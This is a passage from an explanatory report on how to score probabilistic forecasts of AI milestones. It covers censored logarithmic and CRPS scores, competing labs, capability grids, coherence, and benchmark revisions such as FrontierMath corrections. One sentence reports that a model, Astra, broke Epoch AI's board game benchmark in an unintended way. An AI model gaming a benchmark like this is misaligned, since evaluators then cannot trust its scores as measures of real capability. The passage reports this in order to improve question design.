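Here *t* is the date of the event and *F* is the forecast, as before. This score is usually called the *threshold-weighted CRPS* because it gives full weight to every cut-off date before τ and none to those after. In the running example, a score that stops at the end of 2027 doesn't need a date for the 30% probability of "not in 2027", even if part of that 30% means "never".

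The logarithmic version has two cases:

- if the event happened before τ, the loss is −ln *f*(*t*), where *f* is the forecast's probability density at the date of the event;
- if it has not happened by τ, the loss is −ln(1 − *F*(τ)), that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet".

Both scores stay proper because the scorer applies an ordinary proper rule to a forecast and an outcome in which everything after τ is lumped together. A forecaster with beliefs *F* also has beliefs about this lumped outcome, namely *F* with everything after τ lumped together, so the best report is one whose lumped version matches those beliefs. De Punder and colleagues prove the general theorem, and Taggart and colleagues give a short proof for a fixed date. However, forecasters have a reason to be honest only about dates before τ, because how they spread the remaining probability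 over later dates doesn't affect the score.

In the running example, the date probabilities are 0.40 for the first half of 2027, 0.30 for the second half and 0.30 for "not in 2027". If the milestone has not been reached by the end of June, the logarithmic loss so far is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. If it is then reached in the second half, the forecaster should be scored on the probability of that outcome given that it did not happen in the first half, which is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. This adds −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The total is 1.20, the same as the loss from scoring the forecast once in December, −ln 0.30. The two methods agree because the probabilities of successive stages multiply, so their logarithms add.

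| What happens | Logarithmic score, end of June | Added by December | Total | Ranked probability score, end of June | Added by December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone in first half | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Milestone in second half | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Not in 2027 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The ranked probability score, which is the CRPS with only two cut-off dates, also adds up over the cut-off dates. The logarithmic score is final once the event has happened, but the CRPS keeps growing afterwards. If the milestone is reached before December, a forecaster who gave it only a 70% chance of coming by then is still penalized at the December cut-off for being 30 percentage points short.

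Until a milestone is reached, a provisional score on that milestone alone always favours whoever expects it latest, even though the score is proper in expectation. For example, a forecaster who says "never" has a logarithmic loss of zero until the milestone is reached, when the loss becomes infinite.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one person's median date for a very advanced system is 2035 and another's is 2050, and they give it a 5% and a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, their log losses are 0.051 and 0.020. The difference is only 0.03, although their medians are 15 years apart, because their forecasts for later years can't be scored yet.

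Forecasters' rankings can change with the cut-off τ even when their forecasts stay the same. In the Australian simulation, one forecaster knew two of the three parts but expected the third to be three times too long, while another knew only one part and had the right probabilities for the rest. With a cut-off at six months, the first forecaster had the better average score, 0.380 against 0.440. At twelve months, the second did better, 0.920 against 0.943. The first forecaster's extra knowledge helped most with products that failed early, while the overestimate of the third part worsened the score later.

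### Floods and wind

Taggart and colleagues tried the method on two of the Bureau's forecasting problems, the first of which was predicting when a river would pass a flood level. Two systems forecast river heights at eight places in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment for the following seven days, at 665 issue times between May 2024 and July 2025. Most of the data were censored. In more than 81% of cases the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days, and many of the simulations in each forecast did not reach it either. With a score that needs two exact dates, they would have had to discard nearly all of these data.

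The first system's average threshold-weighted CRPS for minor floods was 3.29 hours, against 3.74 for the second (lower is better). The first also scored better for moderate floods (0.62 against 0.82) and major ones (0.001 against 0.009), and all three differences were statistically significant. When the scorers reduced each forecast to the interval containing its middle 50%, the first system still led for minor floods, 3.77 hours to 4.01, but that difference could easily be chance. Reducing the forecasts to ranges seems to have removed some of the information that separated the two systems.

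The second problem was to forecast when the wind in Botany Bay, Sydney, would first pass 15 knots within an 18-hour window. The raw output of a weather model, read as one exact time, had an average loss of 6.02 hours in 2024. The Bureau's researchers used the 2023 data to correct the model's typical errors and turn each time into an interval, which cut the loss to 2.66 hours.

These examples show that the arithmetic works when most outcomes are censored, but they are less encouraging about how fast anyone could learn from AI milestones. The wind correction relied on a year of daily forecasts in which 73% of the events occurred. Rarer events would need more data, according to the paper, and scores on a given benchmark pass 70% for the first time only once.

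### Forecasts that name one date

Many AI forecasts consist of a single date, so the scorer has to decide what it means. If the date is the forecaster's median, with the event equally likely to come before or after it, the scorer can cut off both the forecast and the event at the evaluation date τ and use the difference between them as the loss. Suppose we read OpenAI's target for an automated researcher as a median of the end of March 2028 and evaluate it at the end of 2027. If there is no such system by then, both dates become the end of 2027 and the loss is zero. If the system arrived at the end of June 2027, the loss is six months, because the three months from January to March 2028 don't count. If we instead evaluate the forecast at the end of September 2028 and there is still no system, the loss is six months and could rise later.

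The same approach works for other quantiles, such as the date by which a forecaster is 90% sure the event will have happened. The loss for this date is 0.9 for each month the event comes after it and 0.1 for each month the event comes before it, again after cutting off both dates at τ. The loss for a range between two quantiles is the sum of their losses.

Taggart and colleagues prove that no score can reward people for reporting their true mean date if the evaluation may come before the event. Suppose two people make forecasts at the start of 2027, and both put 80% on the end of that year. The first puts the other 20% on the end of 2032 and the second on the end of 2037, so their mean dates are the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. If the evaluation takes place at the end of 2030, the scorer will see either that the event happened at the end of 2027 or that it hasn't happened yet. Both forecasters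 give these two outcomes the same probabilities, so under any score the same answer is best for both of them, and it can't match both means. The median avoids this problem because it is the end of 2027 for both. Anyone who wants to grade a group's forecast before every event has happened should therefore not publish the average of its members' dates.

The paper cites a proof that, for a continuous quantity such as a date, no score makes the most likely value, or mode, the best answer, even when all the dates are known. The dates in *AI 2027* therefore can't be scored fairly on their own, because they belong to a most likely path.

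### When the outcome decides the evaluation date

All of this depends on fixing τ without regard to the outcome. Suppose a reviewer plans to score the running example at the end of June 2027 but postpones to December whenever a breakthrough looks imminent, and suppose for simplicity that the reviewer is always right about this. If the milestone comes in the second half of the year, the forecaster's loss depends on the probability given to the second half. If it doesn't come in 2027, the reviewer scores in June, and the loss depends on the probability given to "not by the end of June", which includes the probability given to the second half.

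Probability placed on "not in 2027" helps only if the milestone is not reached that year, while probability placed on the second half of 2027 helps both in that case and if the milestone is reached in the second half. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.40 for the first half, 0.30 for the second half and 0.30 for "not in 2027" has an expected loss of 0.88 when reporting them honestly. The lowest expected loss, 0.67, comes from reporting 0.40, 0.60 and 0. The reviewer's decision to wait therefore gives the forecaster a reason to say that the milestone is certain to come in 2027, despite believing the chance is only 70%.

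Several forecasting platforms made a similar mistake in their scoring. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined a rule that averages a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. If a question was due to stay open for 100 days but resolved after 10, the platform divided by 10, so each of those ten days counted ten times as much as it would have if the question had stayed open for all 100.

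Their main example is a question that is due to stay open for 52 weeks. There is a 10% chance that the event happens at the end of the second week, and otherwise it won't happen at all. The forecaster reports *p* for two weeks, then drops to zero if nothing has happened. If the event happens, the average runs over two weeks and the score is (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, the same two weeks are spread over the whole year and the score is (2/52)*p*². The expected loss is

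0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

*p* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.743

The forecaster believes the probability is 10% but minimizes their expected loss by reporting 74%. That loss is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest report, so a dishonest forecaster seems about three times as good.

The general formula for a belief *q* is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*), where *w* is the early period's share of the question's full length. As *w* shrinks, the best report approaches 100%, however small *q* is. (The paper gives 99.86% for a 1% event that can happen only on the first day of a two-year question. This comes from putting 1 into the formula instead of 0.01, and the correct figure is 88%.)

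Questions about AI milestones are usually prone to this distortion, because a question like "Will any lab do this by December?" can resolve early only as "yes". The effect is milder in the running example. If a milestone in either half of 2027 resolves the question at the end of that half, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 79% during the first half. The distortion is worst when all the chance of the event falls at the start, for example just before an expected product launch.

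It is harder to tell whether the rule changed what people wrote. Sempere and Lawsen show a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high, as the rule would encourage. They don't think forecasters did this on purpose. People may learn from the scores they receive, or those who already tend to forecast this way may rank highest. One question is weak evidence for either explanation, and Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on earlier research findings was small. The rule may still matter for selection, since Good Judgment recruited its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% on that site.

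In 2021, Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other platforms running on Cultivate Labs software used the rule. Good Judgment told the two researchers that it had known about the flaw since a US government forecasting programme in the 2010s, where other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that its in-house platform for Superforecasters used a proper rule. Platforms can change their rules, so anyone relying on a track record should check whether the platform currently divides by 10 or by 100 when a 100-day question resolves on day 10.

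Dividing by the question's full planned length fixes this. In the example, the expected loss becomes (2/52) × [0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9*p*²], which is lowest at 10%. Metaculus does this by scoring every moment between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. Its help page illustrates this with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could gain by saying nearly 100% at the start, when only a "yes" can resolve the question, and lowering their forecasts later. The site suggests treating each day as a separate question whose weight can't be changed after the answer is known.

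The disadvantage is that forecasters score very little when an event they correctly predicted happens early. On the scale that Metaculus uses, where higher is better and zero means no better than chance, an 80% forecast that comes true is worth 68 points. If the question was due to run for 52 weeks and resolves after two, the forecaster keeps 2.6 of them. Enough users complained that the site added an entry called "Why did I get a small score when I was right?" to its help page. But letting forecasters keep the full score would reward them for exaggerating.

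### What survival analysis adds

Medical researchers have been scoring censored predictions for much longer than AI forecasters have, but their usual practice isn't a safe model. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 92 recent survival analysis papers and found that about 72% used measures that didn't fit their stated aims. The most common measure, the concordance index, checks only whether a model puts cases in the right order, so a forecaster who predicts that every milestone will take twice as long as it does gets a perfect score.

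*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that several common scores are improper under censoring. For each one, it gives a false forecast that scores better than the true one. It also proves that the censored logarithmic score is proper, and this score ranks the true forecast first in every case.

| Common score | True forecast | False forecast | Censored logarithmic loss, true forecast | Censored logarithmic loss, false forecast |
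|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance over time (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.749 | 1.375 | 11.029 |
| Brier score at one date, reweighted for censoring | 0.220 | 0.204 | 1.795 | 1.820 |
| Survival-CRPS | 3.884 | 1.646 | 0.513 | 0.626 |

*Countdown Regression* (2018), by Avati and colleagues, introduced the survival-CRPS as a proper rule, but it can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the event has not happened by τ, it is identical to the threshold-weighted CRPS. If the event has happened, the survival-CRPS also adds up the error at cut-off dates after τ. In the running example, evaluated at the end of June, the forecaster's probability for December then counts only if the milestone has already been reached. The forecaster believes 70% for December but does best to report 100%, which lowers the expected loss from 0.276 to 0.24. A provisional score based on the CRPS therefore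 has to stop the integral at the same date whether or not the event has happened.

The reweighted Brier score in the table has a different weakness, which lies in its weights. In most medical studies, patients drop out at unpredictable times, so researchers give extra weight to the outcomes they observed to make up for those they lost. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proved that extended versions of several familiar rules are proper if the weights are correct, but the correct weights depend on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. One workaround is to take the weights from the forecast being scored. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, tested this in four simulated settings, each with five forecasts including the true one. The logarithmic version ranked the true forecast second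 in three settings, and the Brier version ranked it last in one.

If the scorer announces the cut-off τ beforehand, forecasts of AI milestones avoid this difficulty and are easier to score in this respect than forecasts about patients. Jonkers and colleagues note that a cut-off fixed by design needs no weights.

There is some disagreement about whether the censored logarithmic score is proper. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) finds that both it and the Brier-type scores are strictly proper if every event is eventually observed, but can become improper when observation ends first. The logarithmic score seems safe when the cut-off is fixed in advance, because it is proper for any list of outcomes and "not yet" is one more outcome on the list. But it gives forecasters no reason to be careful about dates after the cut-off. In the simulations by Zobolas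 and colleagues, it also behaved as a proper score should and separated good forecasts from bad ones better than the Brier-type scores. They recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable comparison, which is more than most collections of AI milestones contain.

A fixed evaluation date doesn't prevent censoring when a question becomes void, as the survey question about OpenAI's persuasion rating did, or when a benchmark disappears. If owners tend to retire benchmarks when models are close to the maximum score, the milestones that go unobserved are those that were about to happen. Scoring them as "not yet" on the day of retirement would penalise forecasters who expected early dates and were about to be proved right. Jonkers and colleagues point out that when the reason for censoring is connected with the event in a way that the data don't record, the size of the distortion generally can't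 be determined from the data alone. The question writer has to plan for this beforehand, for example by naming a substitute benchmark or promising to pay for the old one to be run until the evaluation date.

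## How can the company and the capability level be added to the date?

A forecast that some lab will reach 70% in 2027 is more useful, but harder to score, if it also names the lab. Medical statisticians face the same problem with causes of death. A patient in a cancer study may die of cancer or of heart disease, and whichever happens first prevents the other. These mutually exclusive ways for an event to occur are called *competing risks*. For an AI milestone, the event is a model reaching the level, and the companies are the competing causes.

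Forecasting each company separately and treating a rival's win as censoring, as if lab A had dropped out of the study when lab B reached 70%, overstates each company's chance of winning. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, point out that this method gives the risk in a world where the rival causes don't exist. In the running example, lab A has a 0.30 chance of winning in the first half of 2027 and, if nobody has won by then, a 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 chance in the second half. Treating lab B's wins as censoring gives lab A a chance of 1 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.475 for the whole year, instead of the forecaster's 0.45. For lab B, the same method gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.325 instead of 0.25. The two add up to 0.80, although the forecaster thinks there is only a 0.70 chance that any lab will get there. *Competing Risks* (2025) shows that the overstatement grows with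 the chance that a competing event comes first, which is why the weaker lab's figure is further off.

Lab B can still reach 70% after lab A has, whereas a patient who has died of one cause can't die of another. A scorer can therefore also ask for a date for each lab and score each one by the methods for single dates. But separate forecasts don't determine how likely each lab is to be first unless the forecaster also says how the dates depend on each other.

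### A logarithmic score for date and company

*A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (Guan, 2021) extends the censored logarithmic score to several causes. If company *k* reaches the milestone first, at date *t* no later than the evaluation date τ, the loss is −ln *f*ₖ(*t*), where *f*ₖ(*t*) is the probability the forecaster gave to that company and date. If no company has reached it by τ, the loss is −ln(1 − *F*(τ)), as in the version for dates alone.

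Guan's proof is short. The scorer observes either a date and a company or that the question is still open at some date. The probability of each observation is the product of one factor that comes from the forecast and another that depends only on when observation stops. The second factor is the same for an honest and a dishonest report, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. As in the proof for the ordinary logarithmic score, the expected advantage of honesty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

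The proof assumes that the time when observation stops is independent of both the date and the company. Guan states that the rule is strictly proper for any distribution of stopping times, but this is not quite true, because if the scorer always stops at τ, two reports that differ only after τ get the same score. The same was true when only the date was uncertain.

Because the probabilities of date and company multiply, the score splits into two parts:

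−ln *P*(date and company) = −ln *P*(date) − ln *P*(company, given the date)

If lab B wins in the second half, the running example and its independent version have the same losses when the date and company are scored separately, 1.20 on the date and 1.39 on the company. Under the joint score, the date part is still 1.20 for both, but lab B has half of the second-half probability in the running example, which adds 0.69, and only 0.36 of it in the independent version, which adds 1.03. The totals are 1.90 and 2.23.

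| What happens | Date part, both forecasts | Company part, running example | Company part, independent version | Total, running example | Total, independent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, first half | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Lab B, first half | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.03 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| Lab A, second half | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| Lab B, second half | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.90 | 2.23 |
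| Neither in 2027 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts by 0.01 because of rounding.)

The independent version does better in two of the five cases. The running example's average advantage is only 0.023 if its probabilities are right, so one milestone provides very little evidence about which forecaster understands the race better.

The split is useful for diagnosis, since a forecaster may predict dates well but have a poor sense of which company is ahead. The score can also be split in the other order, with the company first. In the running example, if Lab B wins in the second half, the penalty is 1.39 for the company and 0.51 for the date given that company, which again totals 1.90. So "the date part of the score" is ambiguous unless the scorer says which part comes first.

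### A Brier score for each company

Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, give a Brier-type alternative. The scorer chooses a series of cut-off dates. At each one, every company has a *cumulative incidence* *F*ₖ(*t*), which is the probability that company *k* will have got there first by date *t*. The scorer compares it with 1 if that has happened and with 0 if it hasn't:

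BS(*t*) = Σₖ (*F*ₖ(*t*) − 1{company *k* was first by *t*})²

and adds up the results over the cut-off dates. The paper also weights the observations for censoring, which isn't necessary if the scorer announces the cut-off dates beforehand.

This score also separates the running example from the independent version on average, because their cumulative incidences for June differ (0.30 and 0.10 against 0.257 and 0.143). But on a given outcome it can rank the two forecasts differently from the logarithmic score. If lab B wins in the second half, the running example scores 0.865 and the independent version 0.852, whereas the logarithmic score favours the running example. At the end of June nobody has won, and the running example is penalised more for having put 0.30 on lab A. At the end of December both forecasts have lab B at 0.25, so the running example gets no credit for having expected lab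 B's chances to come late. Both rules are proper, and the running example's forecaster would expect to do better under either. The logarithmic score suits anyone who wants a single late win by lab B to count as evidence for the running example.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers trained a model called SurvivalBoost with a logarithmic version of this rule and compared it with seven other competing-risks models. They tested the models on simulated data with known true probabilities and on a registry of about 470,000 breast cancer patients, with causes of death in three groups. SurvivalBoost trained fastest on both datasets and had the best Brier score, added up over time.

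The 2026 paper tested the rule more carefully. It trained four kinds of neural network with each of three losses on 20 tables of data, ten of them with competing risks, and then tried the same losses on three sets of pathology images. The losses included Guan's score and the weighted logarithmic loss from 2024. The weighted loss beat the other two on all 20 tables. Where there were competing risks, the choice of loss changed the Brier score about twice as much as the choice of network did. Guan's score is also strictly proper, so propriety alone can't explain the difference. Part of the lead may come from the judging criterion, which, like the winning loss, uses cumulative incidences at a series of dates. The experiment tests which rule is best for training a model on censored data, which isn't quite the same as which is best for grading forecasters.

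Alberge and colleagues also compared their models on six metrics, and only the two strictly proper ones, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, separated the models clearly. All the models looked alike on the concordance index, including one whose training loss rewards good ordering. Ranking AI forecasters by whether they ordered the labs correctly would probably also fail to separate them clearly.

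### Other companies, mergers, ties and unreleased models

These scores work only if the outcome falls into exactly one cell. With companies, that takes some planning.

The running example has two labs, but a real question also needs a cell for "other company". Forecasters tend to give this cell too little probability. *The "Other" Option*, a chapter of an online book on forecasting, explains that the small chances of many unlisted candidates may add up to a substantial one, and that people find it easier to picture a named favourite winning. If ten unlisted developers each have a 1% chance, "other" should get 10%. A forecaster who gives it 2% has a logarithmic loss of 3.91 when one of them wins, compared with 2.30 for a forecaster who gives it 10%.

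Forecasts about companies can also add up to more than 100% if each company has its own yes-or-no question. Metaculus gave this as a reason when it introduced multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities must sum to 100%. It scores these questions using only the probability given to the option that comes true.

Scorers can agree on a result and still disagree about which company achieved it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, a harness that an academic team had built on top of Astra, solved nine. Suppose the question had been which company would be first to reach 80%. A scorer could defend "OpenAI", because ProofCouncil ran on its model, or "other", because OpenAI's own entry fell short. A forecaster who gave OpenAI 0.60 and "other" 0.05 would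 lose 0.51 if the answer were "OpenAI" and 3.00 if it were "other".

Mergers raise a similar problem. One prediction market asks which company will have the best model at the end of 2026. Under the rules on Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2026*, the winner is the company that owns the top-ranked model at noon on December 31. If lab A buys lab B in November, a win by lab B's model goes to lab A, so forecasters have to include that possibility in their probability for lab A. Adding the two labs' probabilities together after a merger looks fairer, but it reliably rewards honest forecasts only if the merger is unrelated to the race. Labs that are falling behind are probably more likely to sell, so a merger is evidence about who would have won, and forecasters may expect a better score from reporting probabilities they don't believe.

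The same market breaks ties in rank by unrounded score, then by alphabetical order of company name. The alphabetical rule arbitrarily favors Anthropic over OpenAI, but it guarantees a single winner, and forecasters know it beforehand. A scorer could instead give each of two tied companies half the outcome and average the two logarithmic losses. This is also proper, as long as forecasters understand that they are reporting each company's expected share of the win.

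Ties are likely when an organisation tests many systems at once. First Proof ran all its October tests between October 2 and 5, so two systems that passed a threshold in that batch would have tied. Testing in batches also leaves the date uncertain. The best system had solved at most seven problems in June, so AI first became capable of 80% on such a test at some point between June and October. The scorer can set the score to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to that interval. This rule is proper if the schedule of tests doesn't depend on the results. First Proof's next batch is due in the first half of January 2027.

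A company's unreleased models may be ahead of everything on the leaderboard. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* ("Results of the toughest test of mathematical ability are out"; 王, 2026) reports that First Proof's June test admitted only publicly available models, which ruled out Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics. OpenAI was the only large technology company that took part, and the other three entries came from universities. A forecaster who believed Google was ahead in mathematics might have been right but would still have lost on a question about that test. Question writers therefore have to specify whether they mean the first model to reach the level, the first public model to do so, or the first model whose score a named tester publishes. Scorers can usually check only the last of these.

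### Adding the capability level

For a benchmark, let *T*_L be the first date on which any model has scored at least *L*. A forecaster can fill in a grid in which each entry *F*(*L*, *t*) is the probability that some model scores at least *L* by date *t*. The grid below adds a 90% level to the running example.

| Level | By the end of June 2027 | By the end of December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
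| 90% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Each row of the grid is a forecast of when one level will be reached, and each column is a forecast of the best score at one date, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two questions. For example, the best score by the end of December has a 0.30 chance of being below 70%, a 0.35 chance of being at least 70% but below 90%, and a 0.35 chance of being 90% or more.

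The simplest score for the grid adds up the Brier scores of all its entries:

Σ_L Σ_t (*F*(*L*, *t*) − 1{*T*_L ≤ *t*})²

If models reach 70% in the first half of 2027 and 90% in the second half, the loss is (0.40 − 1)² + (0.70 − 1)² + (0.10 − 0)² + (0.35 − 1)² = 0.88. The score is proper because each term is. It stays proper if the scorer gives some entries more weight than others, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. The choice of levels also acts as a weighting, so a grid with levels at 70%, 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% mostly tests how well people forecast the top of the scale.

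The grid above doesn't include how the dates of different levels depend on each other, so two forecasters who disagree about that dependence can submit the same grid and get the same score. One might think that if progress is fast early in the year, it will stay fast. The other might think that once a model has reached 70%, the chance that 90% follows by December is 50%, no matter when it reached 70%.

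| 70% reached in | 90% reached in | Momentum forecaster | 50% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | First half | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First half | Second half | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First half | Not in 2027 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second half | Second half | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Second half | Not in 2027 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Not in 2027 | Not in 2027 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two forecasters get the same summed Brier score whatever happens, but they would give very different advice in July 2027. If a model had reached 70% by then, the momentum forecaster would put the chance of 90% by December at 75%. If a model reached 70% only in the second half of the year, that forecaster would put the chance at 17%. Someone who planned to act on the first milestone would want to know which forecaster to believe, and couldn't learn this from the grid score. The logarithmic score on the six rows separates the two. If 70% comes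 in the first half and 90% in the second, the momentum forecaster loses 1.61 and the other loses 2.30.

A full joint forecast gets large quickly. A grid of five levels by eight quarters has 40 entries, but the five dates can combine in 1,287 ways, counting "not by the end" as a possible date. Adding companies increases the number further. Few people can give sensible probabilities for that many combinations by hand, although a simulation model could.

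### Coherence across levels

A model that has scored 90% has also scored at least 70%, so *T*₉₀ can't come before *T*₇₀, and in any column of the grid the probability for the higher level can't be larger. Along a row, the probabilities can't fall as the date gets later. A forecast that satisfies all such constraints is *coherent*, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced it.

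People easily break these constraints when they answer separate questions about different levels on different days. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.50 to reaching 70% by the end of 2027 and 0.60 to reaching 90% by the same date. Replacing both probabilities with 0.55 improves the summed Brier score whatever happens.

| What happens by the end of 2027 | Loss for 0.50 and 0.60 | Loss for 0.55 and 0.55 |
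|---|---|---|
| Best score is below 70% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Best score is at least 70% but below 90% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Best score is 90% or more | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total loss whatever happens. No other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. The theorem covers a finite list of events and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule that adds up scores over the events, so it applies directly to the grid.

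The proof represents the two probabilities as a point on a square, with the 70% level on one axis and the 90% level on the other. Only three corners are possible outcomes: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points of the triangle between those corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The Brier loss is the squared distance to the corner that comes true, so it falls whatever the outcome. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence, and the same argument holds. The loss falls by at least the divergence between the old point and the new one, which is 0.005 in the example above and grows with the size of the contradiction. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results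 for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules whose total isn't a sum of separate scores for each event.

A scorer could therefore correct every incoherent grid automatically before scoring it, and no forecaster would have grounds to complain. But a coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one. If a model reaches 90% in 2027, the contradictory forecaster above has a loss of 0.41, while a coherent forecaster who said 0.10 and 0.05 has a loss of 1.71.

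The constraints also hold only if "reaching a level" means the same thing at every level. If the 90% question allows any harness and the 70% question requires the standard one, the 90% level can be reached first, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate, and a forecast that gives it the larger probability isn't a mistake. The same is true of levels described in words, such as "research intern" and "automated researcher", unless the definition of the second includes everything in the first.

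### When the benchmark changes

We have assumed so far that the outcome is a fact anyone can look up. In practice, a model's score depends on the benchmark's history, which sometimes changes after people have made their forecasts.

FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, is the clearest case. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

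Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the highest score a model can reach. If correct solutions earn nothing on a third of the problems, a perfect solver scores about 67%, and a 70% milestone is out of reach however good the models get. Forecasters who expected 70% to come late would then score well for a reason unrelated to AI. *Saturation*, the flattening of scores near a benchmark's maximum, has a similar effect at the highest levels in the grid, where the last few points may depend on a handful of faulty problems.

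A correction can also make the date on which a level was first reached earlier. When Epoch AI reruns an older model on the corrected problems, that model may turn out to have been above the threshold for months, perhaps since before an evaluation date that the scorer has already used. The safest remedy is to name the version in the question and count a score only from the day somebody publishes it on that version. If the question instead follows whatever version is current, "reached" should mean "has ever been reached", since a revision could otherwise lower the best score and make a level unreached again.

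Scores on small tests are coarser. First Proof has ten problems per batch, so scores move in steps of ten points, and whether the best model reached 70% in June depended on how a single answer was marked. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, wrote that the model had got "six or seven" right. 王 gave six, while First Proof's October release implies seven. A forecaster who had said 50% on "at least 70% in June" would have a Brier score of 0.25 either way, but one who had said 90% would have 0.01 if the count was seven and 0.81 if it was six.

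By October the best system had nine, so the 80% and 90% levels were both reached between the same two tests. A grid score counts one such surprise once for every level the models jumped over, so extra levels add much less evidence than the number of entries suggests. Each batch also uses new problems, and the October one introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so 70% in June and 70% in October aren't strictly the same level.

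Often nobody has run the test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) observe in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce the open problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve. Because nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, it isn't clear when AI first became able to prove such results. Their own benchmark has 68 open problems and a fixed budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four systems scored 0%. A larger budget might well have produced a higher score, so a capability level measured on this benchmark is specific to the budget.

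Missing tests delay the recorded date and can change the recorded company, since a lab that nobody tests can't be recorded as first. Scoring remains proper if the question is about the first *published* score under stated conditions, because forecasters can then account for the chance that nobody publishes one. Deciding afterwards that some lab "must have" passed the level earlier would undermine this.

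A model can also reach a level in a way that the benchmark's designers didn't intend. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark, and that Epoch AI has started auditing other organisations' benchmarks. Such audits could help question writers choose sound benchmarks, but they should be done before the question opens. If auditors look hardest at benchmarks that a model has just beaten, cancelling questions whose benchmarks fail the audit would cause the same kind of bias against early dates as retiring benchmarks near their maximum.

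## Which rules score the whole joint forecast, and what does each miss?

The logarithmic score evaluates a whole joint forecast, and its loss splits into a part for the date and a part for the company. But like the Brier score, it gives no credit for near misses, such as naming the right company but missing the date by a few months.

The logarithmic score also needs a probability for every combination, but a forecaster who works with a simulation model has only a list of simulated futures. With five levels and eight quarters, there are 1,287 possible combinations of dates, so 1,000 simulated futures leave at least 287 combinations with a probability of zero. If one of those comes true, the loss is infinite. The forecaster can smooth the counts, but then the score partly measures the smoothing. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with their lists of simulated futures, called *ensembles*,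 and often use rules based on distance instead.

### Credit for near misses

Grading a forecast by its average distance from what happened gives credit for near misses, but it can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the three date outcomes of the running example are six months apart. A forecaster who believes their probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and reports them honestly, expects an average distance of 5.4 months. Claiming certainty about the second half of 2027, the middle outcome, lowers this to 4.2 months. The forecaster therefore does best on average by claiming certainty about a period they give only a 30% chance. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, prove that this grade is improper for outcomes linked in a network, such as the places where an epidemic may have started. They prove the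 same for a common shortcut, the distance from the forecaster's single most likely outcome.

Subtracting half the average distance between two outcomes drawn at random from the forecast itself repairs the grade:

S(*p*, *i*) = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *d*(*j*, *i*) − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ *p*ⱼ *p*ₖ *d*(*j*, *k*)

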